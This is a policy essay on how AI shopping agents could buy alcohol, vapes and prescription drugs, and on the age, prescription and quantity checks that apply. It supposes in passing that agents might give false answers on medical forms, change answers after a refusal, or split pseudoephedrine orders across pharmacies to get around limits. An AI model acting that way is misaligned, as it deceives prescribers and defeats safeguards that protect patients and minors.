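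"Know your agent" schemes are named after banks' "know your customer" checks. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal version, in which any agent that does economically significant things would need to belong to a registered entity, called an A-corp, and show its registration when it buys. Businesses would have to check the registration and might share liability if they didn't. After an illegal sale, investigators could find out who was behind the agent, which would give the authorities somebody to pursue. The seller wouldn't ordinarily learn this, so the registration wouldn't help a grocer establish who wants the wine at the time of the sale.

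*AgentDID* (2026) describes signed credentials about an agent's properties. Its sample credential reports a score of 0.785 on a general test of agents and 0.75 on a shopping test, which suggests that the agent is fairly good at shopping. The same format could carry information more useful to a wine merchant, such as an independent tester's finding that the agent reliably stops for proof of age before buying alcohol.

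| Scheme | The agent | The user | The instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | By its key, which doesn't say who runs it | Only that somebody passed the approval screen | Yes |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Helps a shop recognise an existing customer | Little beyond whether the agent is browsing or paying |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | By its key | By a key tied to the user | Yes |
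| Registration, as in *How to Count AIs* | Yes | To investigators, if they need to know | No |
| Credentials, as in *AgentDID* | Yes, with test results | No | No |

AP2 leaves decisions about which agents to trust to the surrounding shopping system. A careful seller would therefore want one scheme to verify the agent and another to verify the user's instruction, and would still need to find out the buyer's age.

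### Tying proof of age to the order

The grocer needs to know that the person who approved this basket is at least 21. AP2 lets anyone define a new condition for a mandate by giving it a name, a data format and a rule for evaluating it. A condition for alcohol might require proof that the approver is at least 21, made for this basket within the last ten minutes. If the phone signed the proof together with the basket's hash, nobody could reuse it for another order.

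The European age app that ageverification.dev specifies presents its proofs through OpenID4VP, a standard way for a website to request a credential from a phone. AP2 can use the same standard to get mandates signed, with a feature that lets the holder approve extra information along with the credential. In principle, a single prompt could read "Prove you are over 21 and approve one bottle of Rioja, $25, from this grocer". The two can't be combined this way yet because the European proofs and AP2's mandates use different data formats, though according to AP2's documentation, other formats could work.

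A link like this would stop the 19-year-old who ordered alone, because their phone holds no proof that they are over 21. On the family account, the request would go to the parent's phone and name the wine. It would not help if the teenager knew that phone's PIN.

In AP2 the agent drafts the mandate and the user approves it, so a 19-year-old's mandate would just leave the age condition out. The seller therefore has to demand proof of age whatever the mandate contains, for example by holding the checkout at `incomplete` until the proof arrives. Putting the condition in the mandate as well would help a parent who wants no alcohol bought without their own proof. A grocer whose software was too old to recognise the condition would have to refuse the order or bring the parent back, because AP2 requires sellers to treat any condition they don't recognise as not met.

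No published specification or pilot seems to join the two. UCP's student example has the right structure, but it is only an illustration, and it concerns a discount. The card industry may be closer. EMVCo's extension to 3-D Secure lets a seller ask the bank whether the cardholder has reached a given age. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a seller or bank to require a 3-D Secure check during an agent's purchase while the user is present. If the bank answered "yes" and also made the cardholder approve the payment in its app, the grocer would know that an adult had just approved this payment. Banks would have to support the extension, but no new credential would be needed. However, the bank doesn't see the basket, so the parent's phone would show something like "$25 to the grocer" and not mention wine.

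### When one agent hires another

A household assistant might pass a request to a specialist wine agent, which might then deal with the shop's agent. AP2 could in principle support passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, but version 0.2 leaves this out of scope.

In the meantime, the open mandate names a single agent's key, so the wine agent can't use the mandate. The assistant could sign for whatever the wine agent finds, but then the grocer wouldn't know that a second agent was involved. It could also lend the wine agent its key, but that would defeat the purpose of having its own key. The user's conditions may also get lost between agents. For example, "red wine, under $40, but check with me first" can easily become "red wine, under $40".

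*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that the user sign a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate specifies whether the agent may delegate further, which actions need fresh human approval, and when the mandate expires. Each time the agent acts, it signs a record showing whether it relied on the mandate or a human approved that particular action. If a human approved it, the record includes that person's passkey signature. A grocer could require a human's signature for alcohol however many agents stood in between. The passkey would show that the right account holder approved the purchase, but the grocer would still need proof of age.

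In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and three colleagues (2026) go further towards joining authority with other evidence. All five are executives of ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services, and the paper describes the company's own system. A verified person grants an agent limited authority, and a permanent record shows who granted it, for what purpose, with which sellers, up to what amounts, and whether the agent may pass it on. The record proves only that the grant was made. The person may since have withdrawn it or lost the right to give it, so the system checks at each purchase whether it is still valid.

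The system keeps evidence separate from authority. Each fact, such as the status of a licence or an identity document, has its own record with a source and expiry date. Before any payment, fixed code checks ten conditions, all of which must hold. They include valid authority, acceptable evidence, up-to-date status, any approvals the purchase needs, and an exact match between the transaction and the one the system evaluated. The system also reserves part of the budget before it approves a payment, so two simultaneous orders can't spend the same money. If a purchase falls outside the grant, for example because the seller is new, a person with their own authority has to approve that exact transaction with a biometric check.

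The wine order lacks that structure. An age record would fit into it easily, although the paper's examples of evidence concern licences, sanctions lists and company ownership. The structure suits businesses best. If a bar lets an agent reorder whisky, the system could check the owner's permission and the current liquor licence together before each payment. But a family has no register of who may act for it, and everyone in the house would need a verified identity before the system could tell the parent from the 19-year-old.

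## Alcohol and tobacco: checking identity at the door

A family's agent can order wine from a grocer using a parent's account, card and date of birth, but someone still has to take the bottle at the door. The courier is the only person involved in the sale who meets the recipient, and if a 19-year-old answers, the courier can see that they look young and ask for a driving licence.

The check has a narrow purpose. It tests the person who takes the goods, who may not be the person who ordered them.

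### What the courier does

Parcel carriers sell sellers an adult-signature service for an extra fee. The label marks the parcel as restricted, and the driver should hand it only to an adult who shows ID and signs. Otherwise the parcel goes back. The check depends on the label, because a driver has no reason to check anyone's age for an unmarked parcel.

Delivery apps put the check on the courier's phone. Uber Eats, DoorDash and Instacart described their procedures to Virginia's alcohol regulator, Virginia ABC, which published them in *Third-Party Delivery Licenses* (2024). An Uber Eats courier looks for signs of drunkenness, asks for a government photo ID, compares the photo with the customer's face and scans the barcode on the back. The app reads the date of birth and expiry date, and the courier can't finish the delivery without the scan. If the customer is under 21, drunk or not there,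 the app directs the courier back to the shop.

Software can calculate a customer's age from a scanned ID, but only the courier can check that the customer's face matches the photo. A 19-year-old with an older sibling's licence will pass the scan. Instacart's couriers can also type in the ID details if a scan fails, although the app makes them wait ten seconds for that option. A courier who doesn't check the photo may well go undetected. A 2022 report found that Oregon's alcohol regulator had no uniform procedures or authority to monitor home deliveries, according to Willamette Week's *Home Delivery Companies Aren't Checking IDs When Dropping Off Booze* (2022).

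Instacart does little to check age before delivery. The customer types a birthday and accepts an agreement, which includes a promise that an adult over 21 will receive the order. Instacart told the regulator that collecting copies of IDs at the time of order would create privacy risks that outweigh the benefit. That is a fair argument, but if Instacart doesn't collect IDs then, an agent can complete every step before the courier arrives and make that promise without anyone in the household having read it.

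Uber Eats stops showing alcohol to customers under 21 after they try to order it a second time. On a shared family account, two refusals at the door might also end the parent's wine orders, which would at least give the parent a reason to talk to the child.

### Four sets of rules

| Where | Check at handover | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The recipient must be 21 or over and show valid ID | The driver, and sometimes the delivery company, but not the shop |
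| Louisiana, for delivery companies | Electronic ID check and a signature | The driver for damages, and any permit holder who breaks the rules |
| US federal law on cigarettes and vapes | An adult must show ID, and the seller may not use the US mail | The online seller |
| England and Wales | An age check under the shop's licence conditions | The seller, unless it can prove a defence |

Under the Texas Legislature's *Consumer Delivery Permit* chapter, the driver may hand alcohol to the buyer, someone the buyer named in advance, or anyone else at the address who is 21 or over. The shop's responsibility ends when it hands the alcohol to the delivery company or its driver. The company is not responsible for a driver's mistake if it did not encourage the mistake and the driver either held a training certificate or used approved software. This usually leaves the driver most exposed to liability,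 but the regulator can still suspend the company's permit if a delivery to a minor involved criminal negligence. The suspension can last up to 90 days for the first violation, six months for the second, and 12 months for a third within three years.

Texas also has a newer and stricter rule. The Texas Legislature's *Deshawn Jagwan Act*, which took effect in September 2025, requires shops to inspect and electronically scan the ID of anyone buying alcohol to take away. Brannon cites the scanning rule in advice to online sellers, but it exempts deliveries under these permits and sealed drinks that customers collect outdoors on the shop's premises. A shop assistant who fails to scan commits a Class A misdemeanour but has a defence if the buyer was 40 or older, according to the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission's *Age Verification*. The business faces no discipline for missed scans until September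 2027. If the scanner reads an ID as valid and the buyer as over 21, the regulator will not penalise the shop even if the buyer turns out to be a minor.

Louisiana requires much more paperwork. Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Alcoholic beverages delivery agreements; requirements; limitations*, a delivery company's courier must check the recipient's age with an approved electronic device and collect a signature. The courier must refuse delivery if the ID looks doubtful or the recipient is drunk or won't sign. The company must carry at least $1 million of liability cover per occurrence and keep a record of each delivery for three years, with the name of the person who placed the order, how they ordered, and the recipient's name, date of birth and signature. Shops that deliver with their own staff have similar duties under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Delivery of alcoholic beverages;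 certain retailers, third parties; requirements; limitations*, but need to keep the records for only two years.

Those records could be unusually useful when agents do the buying. An inspector can see, for example, that a parent is listed as the buyer of twelve bottles but a different name is recorded at the door each time. The Texas Administrative Code's *Alcohol Delivery Compliance Software Applications* requires delivery companies to keep only whether the customer passed the check, the address, the drinks and the times, for at least six months. This is better for privacy, but it would not reveal the pattern. Neither state requires companies to record whether an agent placed the order, though Louisiana's "method of the order" could easily include it.

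For cigarettes and vapes, the main federal law is the PACT Act. Leas (2026) explains in *From Click to Doorstep* that online sellers have to register with the federal firearms and tobacco agency and with state tax authorities, file monthly reports, and obey local bans on flavoured products. State attorneys general, cities and tribes can sue sellers who don't comply. The Act also requires checking the buyer's details against a database at the time of sale and checking ID on delivery.

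### The British defence

Under the Licensing Act 2003, which covers England and Wales, selling alcohol to anyone under 18 is an offence punishable by an unlimited fine. Sellers have a defence if they believed the buyer was 18 or over and took all reasonable steps to find out. Asking the buyer for evidence of age that would convince a reasonable person meets the second requirement. If the sale happened because of someone else's act or failure, such as an employee's, the business has a defence if it proves that it exercised all due diligence to prevent it. Shops therefore keep training records and logs of refused sales. Two illegal sales at the same premises within three months are a separate offence, for which a court can also suspend the right to sell alcohol for up to three months.

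This defence fits purchases by agents badly, because a shop that accepts a date of birth from an agent has not asked the individual for anything. The shop would probably need a check at the door, or a proof-of-age credential, to show that it took all reasonable steps. The Act also excuses a seller when nobody could have suspected from the buyer's appearance that they were under 18, but an online shop never sees the buyer.

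Yet the law on handing over alcohol at the door is loose. The Act forbids shop staff from knowingly delivering alcohol to a child, except at the place where the buyer lives or works. A driver who hands a parent's wine to a 16-year-old at home therefore does not commit that offence. Shops' licence conditions require a policy of asking anyone who looks under 18 for ID before serving them, but a driver for an outside delivery company does not hold the licence. *Availability of Alcohol on an Online Third-Party Delivery Platform Across London Boroughs*, a study of alcohol outlets on Deliveroo, concluded that drivers with no legal responsibility for age checks often make these deliveries, and called for an update of the Act.

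### How hard the penalties bite

American states often punish the person who made the sale. In California, a clerk who sells to a minor faces a fine of at least $250 and 24 to 32 hours of community service for a first violation, and the state may fine the business or suspend or revoke its licence, according to the Orange County Sheriff's Department (2026). Movendi International's *California, USA* reported that in 2020 the state's regulator could not sanction delivery apps and warned that it would act against drivers and restaurants instead.

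Sellers ought to fear losing their licence more than any other penalty, but it rarely happens. Bend Source found that a seller in Oregon risks losing its licence only after four illegal sales in two years, and that no licence holder there had permanently lost one for selling to a minor in at least five years.

### When minors place the order

In the first careful American test, published in 2012, eight underage participants tried to buy alcohol from 100 popular online sellers, using prepaid Visa cards and showing their own licences whenever asked. They received 45 of the orders (UNC Center for Health Promotion and Disease Prevention, *Online retailers, shipping companies give minors access to alcohol, study finds*, 2012). Sellers or carriers rejected only 28 because of age. Forty-seven parcels had a label requiring an age check. Drivers refused to hand over 34% of these, left 36% at the door,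 and gave 30% to the underage buyer after looking at the licence or taking the buyer's word.

About 31 labelled parcels therefore reached a minor. The other 14 successful orders presumably had no label, so couriers who followed every label would still have delivered them.

Later tests used decoys, who are minors working under the supervision of officers.

| Test | Attempts | Minor got the alcohol |
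|---|---|---|
| US online sellers, published 2012 | 100 | 45% |
| California delivery drivers, April 2020 | Not given | 79% |
| California delivery drivers, May 2020 | Not given | 53% |
| Virginia delivery apps, 2023 | 31 | 42% |
| Virginia delivery apps, 2024 | Over 200 | About 10% |
| Virginia shops, 2024 | Not given | 13% |
| Oregon licensed premises, since May 2022 | Over 4,000 | 21.7% |

The Californian figures come from Pew Charitable Trusts' *Your To-Go Cocktails Make It Harder to Enforce Underage Drinking Laws* (2022) and date from the first weeks of the pandemic, when companies were rushing to start alcohol delivery. California's regulator later put the rate at 14%, in an email quoted in the R Street Institute's *Alcohol Delivery and Underage Drinking in California*. R Street is a think tank that favours alcohol delivery, and its article gives no sample size, but 14% is close to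 what Virginia found.

Virginia offers the best evidence that door checks can improve. The 2023 sample was only 31, so the true failure rate that year could have been anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths, but the fall to 10% in more than 200 later tests is too large to be chance. Between the two rounds, legislators voted to abolish the delivery companies' licence from July 2026 because of the poor results, and ordered the new tests. Drivers already had to pass a safety course, so the threat of losing the licence and the testing probably did more than the training requirement alone. Virginia ABC (2025) announced that the state had then dropped the expiry date. The 10% may therefore reflect how companies behaved when they knew they were being tested, and whether it lasts depends on continued testing.

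Testing costs little by government standards. The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *Consumer Protection, DMHAS Test Alcohol Delivery Service Compliance* (2025) describes a state programme, funded by a $20,000 grant, that placed underage test orders through apps such as DoorDash and Instacart.

Few young people seem to use delivery to get alcohol, at least so far. A 2022 survey of 784 drinkers aged 18 to 25 in Rhode Island, summarised in *Impact of Alcohol Home Delivery and Other Methods of Obtaining Alcohol*, found that 7.4% had bought alcohol for home delivery or to go. About a tenth of those buyers, roughly six people, were under 21. AI agents could change this by making ordering easier, but nobody appears to have measured their effect.

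### Vapes arrive in plain boxes

Online vape sellers do far worse than the alcohol apps. *Online vape retailers ignore rules meant to protect minors, UCSD study finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a study in which eight pairs of adults ordered flavoured vapes from 78 online shops in October 2023. One member of each pair lived in the city of San Diego, which bans online sales of flavoured products, and the other lived elsewhere in the county. Of the 156 orders, 67% arrived, and the city's ban made no significant difference.

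Couriers rarely checked ID when delivering vapes, according to UC San Diego's *Online E-Cigarette Retailers Fail to Comply with Sale Regulations*. Of the study's buyers, 78% had no contact with the courier, 15% spoke to one who didn't ask for ID, 6% showed an ID that wasn't scanned, and 1% had their ID scanned. The US Postal Service carried 81% of the deliveries, which federal law forbids. That figure overstates how often ordinary customers' vapes travel by post, because the buyers asked for postal delivery wherever a shop offered it, though a lawful seller would not have offered it.

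All the buyers were adults, so the study doesn't show how many minors would have succeeded, only that they would rarely have met an obstacle at the door. Part of the reason is that even a conscientious postal worker could not have known from the packaging that there was anything to check. Only 8.2% of the retailers labelled their parcels as tobacco, as the law requires, according to Leas, who led the study. Most of the others also hid their business name.

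### Two checks, or one check twice

Suppose the check at checkout misses 30% of minors and the check at the door misses 40%. Of 1,000 alcohol orders by minors, 300 get past checkout. If the door check also misses 40% of those 300, minors receive 120 of the orders, or 12%.

The 12% is right only if the two errors are independent, meaning that minors who fool the checkout are no better than other minors at fooling the courier. This is roughly true of a teenager who types in a parent's birthday, which doesn't help when the courier asks for a licence. But a 20-year-old who looks 30 may pass both a facial estimate and a glance at the door, and a minor using an older sibling's licence may also pass both checks. If the door missed 80% of those who got past the checkout, 240 minors would get alcohol. In the worst case, it would miss all of them and 300 would get alcohol. Careless sellers also link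 the two errors, because a shop that doesn't ask for age online is likely to leave off the label too.

The checkout will approve every order that a 19-year-old places through the family's agent on a parent's verified account, because it relies on the parent's age record. Checking the parent's age more carefully doesn't help. Only the ID check at the door can catch underage buyers who use this route.

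| Of 1,000 orders by minors | Door misses 40% | Door misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks, checkout misses 30% | 120 | 30 |
| All orders on a parent's verified account | 400 | 100 |

The first door rate is close to Virginia's in 2023, and the second is Virginia's in 2024. If half the orders came through a parent's account, the totals would be 260 and 65. A more accurate age check when the parent opened the account would not reduce the number of minors who get through using it. More reliable ID checks by couriers would reduce it, as would requiring a new proof of age on the parent's own phone for each order.

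Teenagers could always use a parent's logged-in laptop, but they had to find the shop and get through its checkout. With a household agent they only have to ask, so the share of orders for which the identity check at delivery is the only safeguard will probably rise.

Age checks at purchase and delivery cannot stop an adult who buys for a minor. *A Qualitative Analysis of How Underage Adolescents Access Nicotine Vaping Products* describes a 17-year-old in New Zealand who said that colleagues over 18 ordered vapes to their own homes for her, so both the buyer and the recipient were old enough. The law can only punish the adult afterwards. On one day in March 2026, a Californian operation against such purchases led to 164 citations, according to the California Department of Alcoholic Beverage Control's *ABC Statewide Shoulder Tap Decoy Operation Took Place March 14th* (2026).

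### Lockers, drones and the courier's time

Checking identity at the door is expensive because it needs a person at each end of the handover, and companies keep looking for ways to avoid it. A study cited by Movendi International found that 69% of 65 popular Australian online alcohol sellers would leave an order unattended without having verified the buyer's age. DoorDash forbids its couriers to leave alcohol in a locker. This is sensible for lockers that open with a code, because the code would go to the account, and the AI agent using it could pass the code to whoever had asked for the alcohol.

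Delivery robots and drones raise the same difficulty, and some rules already exclude them. In Louisiana, only a person who is at least 18 and holds a server's permit may deliver alcohol for a delivery company. A locker or robot that required a proof-of-age credential and matched the recipient's face might well check age more strictly than a hurried courier. It would also have to recognize drunk customers, because Texas and Louisiana forbid delivering alcohol to them.

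When a customer fails the ID check, the courier faces an argument on the doorstep and a trip back to the shop, and is usually paid by the delivery. New Zealand policy experts interviewed for *Promoting health in the digital environment* thought that contracted drivers had an incentive not to check. The American apps try to remove that incentive by paying couriers for returns, and in 2024 Instacart paid $15 for each one. Whether that is enough depends on how far away the shop is and what other work the courier gives up.

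Agents could make failed deliveries more common, because an agent that picks the cheapest slot may choose an hour when only a 19-year-old is home. The agent could ask beforehand whether someone of legal age with ID will be there.

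## Medicines and controlled drugs: prescriptions and shared records

A courier can check on a driving licence that a buyer is at least 21, but no document shows whether amoxicillin will help or harm a patient. That depends on the infection, the patient's allergies and whatever else they are taking, so the law leaves the decision to a professional, who assesses the patient at the time and records the judgement in a prescription.

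An agent can send a genuine prescription to a pharmacy as reliably as a person can. The weak point is earlier, when the prescriber gathers information about the patient, because an online prescriber may know only what a person or software entered in a form.

### From consultation to delivery

A user might tell an agent to get weight-loss injections as cheaply as possible. The best-known ones, semaglutide (sold as Wegovy) and tirzepatide (sold in Britain as Mounjaro), are GLP-1 drugs and need a prescription in both the US and the UK. The big AI checkouts exclude medicines, so the agent would have to use an online pharmacy's own website. In a lawful order, the user consults a prescriber, who decides whether the drug is suitable. A pharmacist then checks the dose and any conflicts with the user's other medicines before the pharmacy sends the drug.

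| Step | What an agent can reasonably do | What it should leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a provider | Compare prices and check that the pharmacy is registered | |
| Consultation | Book it, and pass on records the patient has approved | The patient describes the problem, answers the health questions and consents to treatment |
| Prescription | Send it to the pharmacy the patient prefers | The prescriber decides |
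| Pharmacist's check | Supply a list of current medicines | The pharmacist decides, and may question the patient |
| Delivery | Pay, choose a time and track the parcel | Somebody entitled to the medicine takes it |
| Refill | Request a repeat that the prescriber has already authorised | The patient reports any change in health |

Under the General Pharmaceutical Council's *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025), pharmacy staff in Great Britain have to collect facts during the consultation, assess whether the patient can decide about the medicine, and consider whether somebody is pressuring them to get it. Staff can't judge the patient's capacity or detect pressure by exchanging messages with an agent.

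Refills are often the easiest job to hand over to an agent, but US law doesn't allow them for drugs in Schedule II, the most tightly controlled group that doctors can prescribe. That group includes the stimulant Adderall, so an agent told to reorder it every month would need a new prescription each time.

Comparing medicine prices online is risky because many of the cheapest sellers are illegal. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warns that nearly 95% of websites selling prescription drugs break the law, according to Drug Topics' *Online GLP-1 Prescribing Lacks Adequate Safety, Oversight* (2026). For *Multifactor Quality and Safety Analysis of Semaglutide Products Sold by Online Sellers*, researchers chose six rogue websites for test purchases in August 2023 because they appeared most often in search results and were among the cheapest. All six sold semaglutide without a prescription.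 An agent that searched the web for the lowest price would use much the same criteria. A shopping bot in an art project once bought ecstasy because a seller offered it.

Agent providers could prevent most of this by letting their agents buy medicines only from pharmacies on an official register. Britain's pharmacy regulator has published a report on fake online pharmacies, and Bone (2026) is headlined *Search engines could prioritise GB-registered pharmacies to tackle online fakes*. For an agent, a strict list would work better than such a ranking, since an agent may read far down the results to save a few pounds. Registration doesn't guarantee a careful prescriber, though.

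### What a health form lets through

Between August and December 2025, a researcher posing as a patient tried to get GLP-1 drugs from 49 American websites. Chetty, Chen and two colleagues published the results in the medical journal JAMA, and AJMC's *Online GLP-1 Sellers Often Skip Clinician Oversight* (2026) describes them. Forty-five sites issued a prescription and 34 mailed the drug. The median wait for a prescription was a day or less, and two sites took five minutes or less.

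The patient in STOP Obesity Alliance's *The Online GLP-1 Marketplace* (2026) was a 28-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 35, high blood pressure and prediabetes. He was supposed to qualify, so the 92% approval rate is not an error rate. The study is more useful for showing how little the sites did to check his details. All 49 used a questionnaire, but only 13 required a video visit and three a phone call. Conversations lasted a median of nine minutes. Nine sites asked for a photo of his full body or the scales but prescribed after receiving a photo of only his upper body.

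British tests used false details, and they come closer to measuring errors. The consumer group Which? sent pharmacies the genuine weight of an overweight person, a false claim of high blood pressure, which would make that person eligible, and a fake address for the family doctor. Chemist+Druggist's *Online pharmacies named in weight loss jab investigation* names ten pharmacies and what each did:

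| Response | Pharmacies |
|---|---|
| Supplied the drug without checking | Superdrug, MedExpress, Voy, Zava |
| Refused a consultation without genuine doctor's details | Boots, Numan, Morrisons, Pharmacy2U |
| Missed the fake address but wanted proof of high blood pressure | Simple Online Pharmacy, MyJuniper |

Six refusals out of ten offer little protection when the buyer can keep trying. Someone who sent the same false details to three of these ten sellers, chosen at random, would have a five in six chance of finding at least one that supplied the drug. A person has to fill in three long forms to do that, but an agent can do it in a few minutes.

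An agent can also give false answers on a form without anyone deciding to lie. It may take the user's weight from a fitness app last opened two years ago. It may answer "no" to a question about eating disorders because its notes don't mention one. If a site refuses and gives the reason, the agent learns which answer caused the refusal and may change it on the next site. All of these tests used human buyers, so they show what the forms accept but not how often agents would give false answers.

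Photographs don't solve the problem because they can be edited. In STV News' *People with healthy BMI using AI to get weight-loss jabs*, a reporter describes editing a photo with basic software, applying to an online pharmacy and receiving Mounjaro two days later. Young people of healthy weight were doing the same, some with AI. Pharmacy Magazine's *Weight loss drugs available in fish and chip shops* reports that the London Assembly's health committee heard similar evidence about manipulated images.

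In the American results, 34 sites charged the patient and shipped the drug automatically once a clinician had approved it, without asking the patient to confirm the order. An agent that submits the form on such a site is therefore placing an order, and a user who only wanted to know whether they qualified could be charged and sent the drug.

### The British answer is to check somewhere else

The General Pharmaceutical Council's guidance, issued in February 2025, lists medicines that prescribers should not supply on the basis of a questionnaire alone. They include antibiotics, weight-loss drugs, drugs liable to misuse (such as opioids, sedatives and stimulants), drugs that are especially dangerous in overdose, and drugs for conditions that need monitoring.

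For these medicines the prescriber has to check the patient's identity and verify the information independently, by a different route from the one the patient used to provide it. The prescriber might speak to the patient, read the clinical records or contact the patient's doctor. For weight-loss drugs, the prescriber has to verify weight, height or BMI by video, in person, from the records or through another healthcare provider. A phone call isn't enough, presumably because the prescriber can't see the patient. A prescriber who can't verify the information should send the patient elsewhere.

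This works well for purchases by agents, although the Council wrote it with people in mind. A prescriber who reads the patient's weight in the doctor's records does not have to rely on the weight the agent typed.

Not all pharmacies have complied with the guidance. Four well-known pharmacies still supplied the drug in the Which? test, which took place after the guidance came out. Zava told Which? that it relied on the "integrity and honesty" of its patients, and that giving false information broke its terms. That defence is weak when a patient lies and weaker still when an agent fills in the form, because the patient may not know what the form contained. The regulator had taken enforcement action against around 18 pharmacies by the time of the STV News report. The Pharmacists' Defence Association, a union, thought the guidance should have gone further (*GPhC's latest guidance on online prescribing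 still does not go far enough*, 2025).

Even a conscientious online pharmacy may be unable to check what patients tell it. In October 2026, a committee of MPs noted that private providers of weight-loss drugs depend on what patients tell them, and recommended giving properly regulated providers secure access to patient records (Marshall, 2026, *Give private providers secure access to patient records for weight-loss jabs*). Such access would protect against agents better than a longer questionnaire would. It would also let more companies read people's medical histories, so it should be limited to the few facts the prescriber needs.

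### Controlled drugs by video in the United States

American law is stricter about controlled drugs, which it sorts into five schedules by medical use and potential for abuse. In 2001 Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old, died of an overdose of Vicodin, a painkiller he had got from an online pharmacy on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 therefore requires a doctor to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. There are seven exceptions for telemedicine, such as when the patient is in a registered hospital.

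During the pandemic the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency responsible for controlled drugs, let doctors prescribe them remotely without that examination. It extended the arrangement four times, most recently to 31 December 2026, as the American Society of Addiction Medicine (2025) reported. A permanent replacement arrived only this week. DEA (2026) announced it on 2 December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. These are the main ways in which a doctor will be able to prescribe:

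| Route | Drugs | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| In-person examination | Schedules II to V | At least one examination |
| Temporary authority | Schedules II to V | Ends on 15 August 2027, except for doctors whose applications are pending |
| Telemedicine Prescribing Registration | Schedules III to V, including Xanax | DEA registers the prescriber |
| Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration | Schedules II to V, including Adderall | As above, and only for seven specialties |
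| Phone call for opioid addiction | Buprenorphine, a treatment in Schedule III | Six months' supply at first, after a check of the state's prescription database |

*Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists the seven specialties as psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. Kuntz writes that clinicians will need the new registration from 1 January, but nobody will be able to get one by then, since DEA expects to open applications by 15 June. DEA's rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), extends the temporary authority to 15 August, and anyone who applies by that date may continue while DEA considers the application. The buprenorphine exception comes from a separate rule, which NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards, summarises.

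This system helps control purchases by agents because an identifiable clinician has to answer for each prescription. That clinician must verify the patient's identity, although photo ID other than a government document will be acceptable, according to the American Medical Association's *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*. An agent can book the appointment but can't appear on camera in the patient's place without deliberate fraud. DEA dropped a proposal to register telemedicine platforms, which leaves a gap because the platform designs the intake form and decides whether to accept one from an agent.

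Critics think the rule is too loose. Dan Reck, who runs a company that treats opioid addiction, told the DEA in 2023 that some telemedicine-only providers could become "buprenorphine mills" without regular in-person visits and drug testing. *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) also quotes Sid Khurana, a Las Vegas psychiatrist, who described a patient in rural Nevada facing a six-hour drive to continue treatment. Requiring an in-person examination for every prescription would stop nearly every agent that misreports its user's health, but it would also keep many truthful patients from getting treatment.

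Doctors using the new registrations must also consult prescription drug monitoring programmes, which are state databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. DEA had proposed a nationwide check but concluded it was impracticable. Doctors must instead check the databases of the patient's state, their own state, any state that shares data with either, and any other state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription. If a patient's agent consults doctors across the country, those doctors will see the patient's earlier prescriptions only where the databases connect.

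### Six shops and 18 grams

A shared record matters most when each sale is legal on its own, as with pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can be made into methamphetamine. US federal law doesn't require a prescription for it, but limits each buyer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, or 7.5 grams in 30 days by mail order. Shops keep it out of customers' reach, check photo ID and record each sale in a logbook, which the buyer signs.

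Suppose an agent reserves 3 grams at each of six pharmacies, and its user collects all six orders in one afternoon. Each sale looks legal to the pharmacy making it, but the total of 18 grams is five times the daily limit and twice the monthly one. If the pharmacies kept paper logbooks, the six books would together record every purchase, but nobody would have added them up.

People have long split orders to get around purchase limits, and it is mostly tedium that holds them back. An agent removes the tedium from every step except collection. It might also split an order innocently. If a website rejects a basket as too large, the agent may treat the limit like a "two per customer" rule on discounted washing powder and buy the rest elsewhere.

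Many states therefore require pharmacies to use an electronic register, usually the National Precursor Log Exchange. The pharmacy enters the buyer's ID details and the quantity. The register adds up that person's recent purchases from all connected shops and shows within seconds whether the sale would break a limit. In the example, it would allow the first 3 grams and block the second purchase, because the total of 6 grams would exceed the 3.6-gram limit. The check works the same way whether a person or an agent placed the order.

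The register counts purchases per person, so it doesn't detect six people each buying 3 grams for the same organiser. Drug makers have recruited buyers this way for years, and buyers can also evade the register with false ID.

Sharing these records also reduces privacy. A database that police can search holds the names of many people who were only treating a blocked nose. The state prescription databases are more sensitive, since they reveal who takes medicine for anxiety, chronic pain or addiction. The US Supreme Court upheld New York's central file of such prescriptions in 1977, but patients may still avoid treatment if they fear being on a list.

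Some loss of privacy is unavoidable. The European age app gives each shop a fresh proof so that two shops can't tell they have the same customer, but a quantity limit works only if they can. A register could still protect privacy better by storing a code instead of a name, answering only yes or no, and deleting each entry after 30 days, since the limit doesn't depend on older purchases. Police would object, because names help them find the people behind the purchases. They may be right about pseudoephedrine, but a register without names would be enough for a medicine that mainly endangers the person taking it.

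Most medicines have no shared register. The General Pharmaceutical Council expects online pharmacies to have automated systems that flag several orders to one address, one person with several accounts, different names with the same payment details, and requests that are too large or too frequent. But each pharmacy can check only its own orders. The payment check will also weaken if agents pay with substitute card numbers, as ChatGPT Wallet does, because two orders on one card may no longer show matching payment details.

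The American GLP-1 study found the same gap between prescribers. Three clinicians each prescribed to the same supposed patient through two or more websites. Two sites told the researcher they tracked prescriptions across platforms, yet one of them reversed a clinician's refusal and issued the drug after the patient asked for a refund. GLP-1 drugs aren't controlled substances, so the state databases generally don't cover them.

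### When software renews the prescription

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic renews existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covered about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excluded controlled drugs. According to the company and the state at launch, the system retrieves the patient's prescription history, asks the questions a doctor would ask, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

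Renewals are a sensible place to try this. A doctor has already judged that the drug suits the patient, so the only remaining check is whether anything has changed. People can also come to harm if they run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment.

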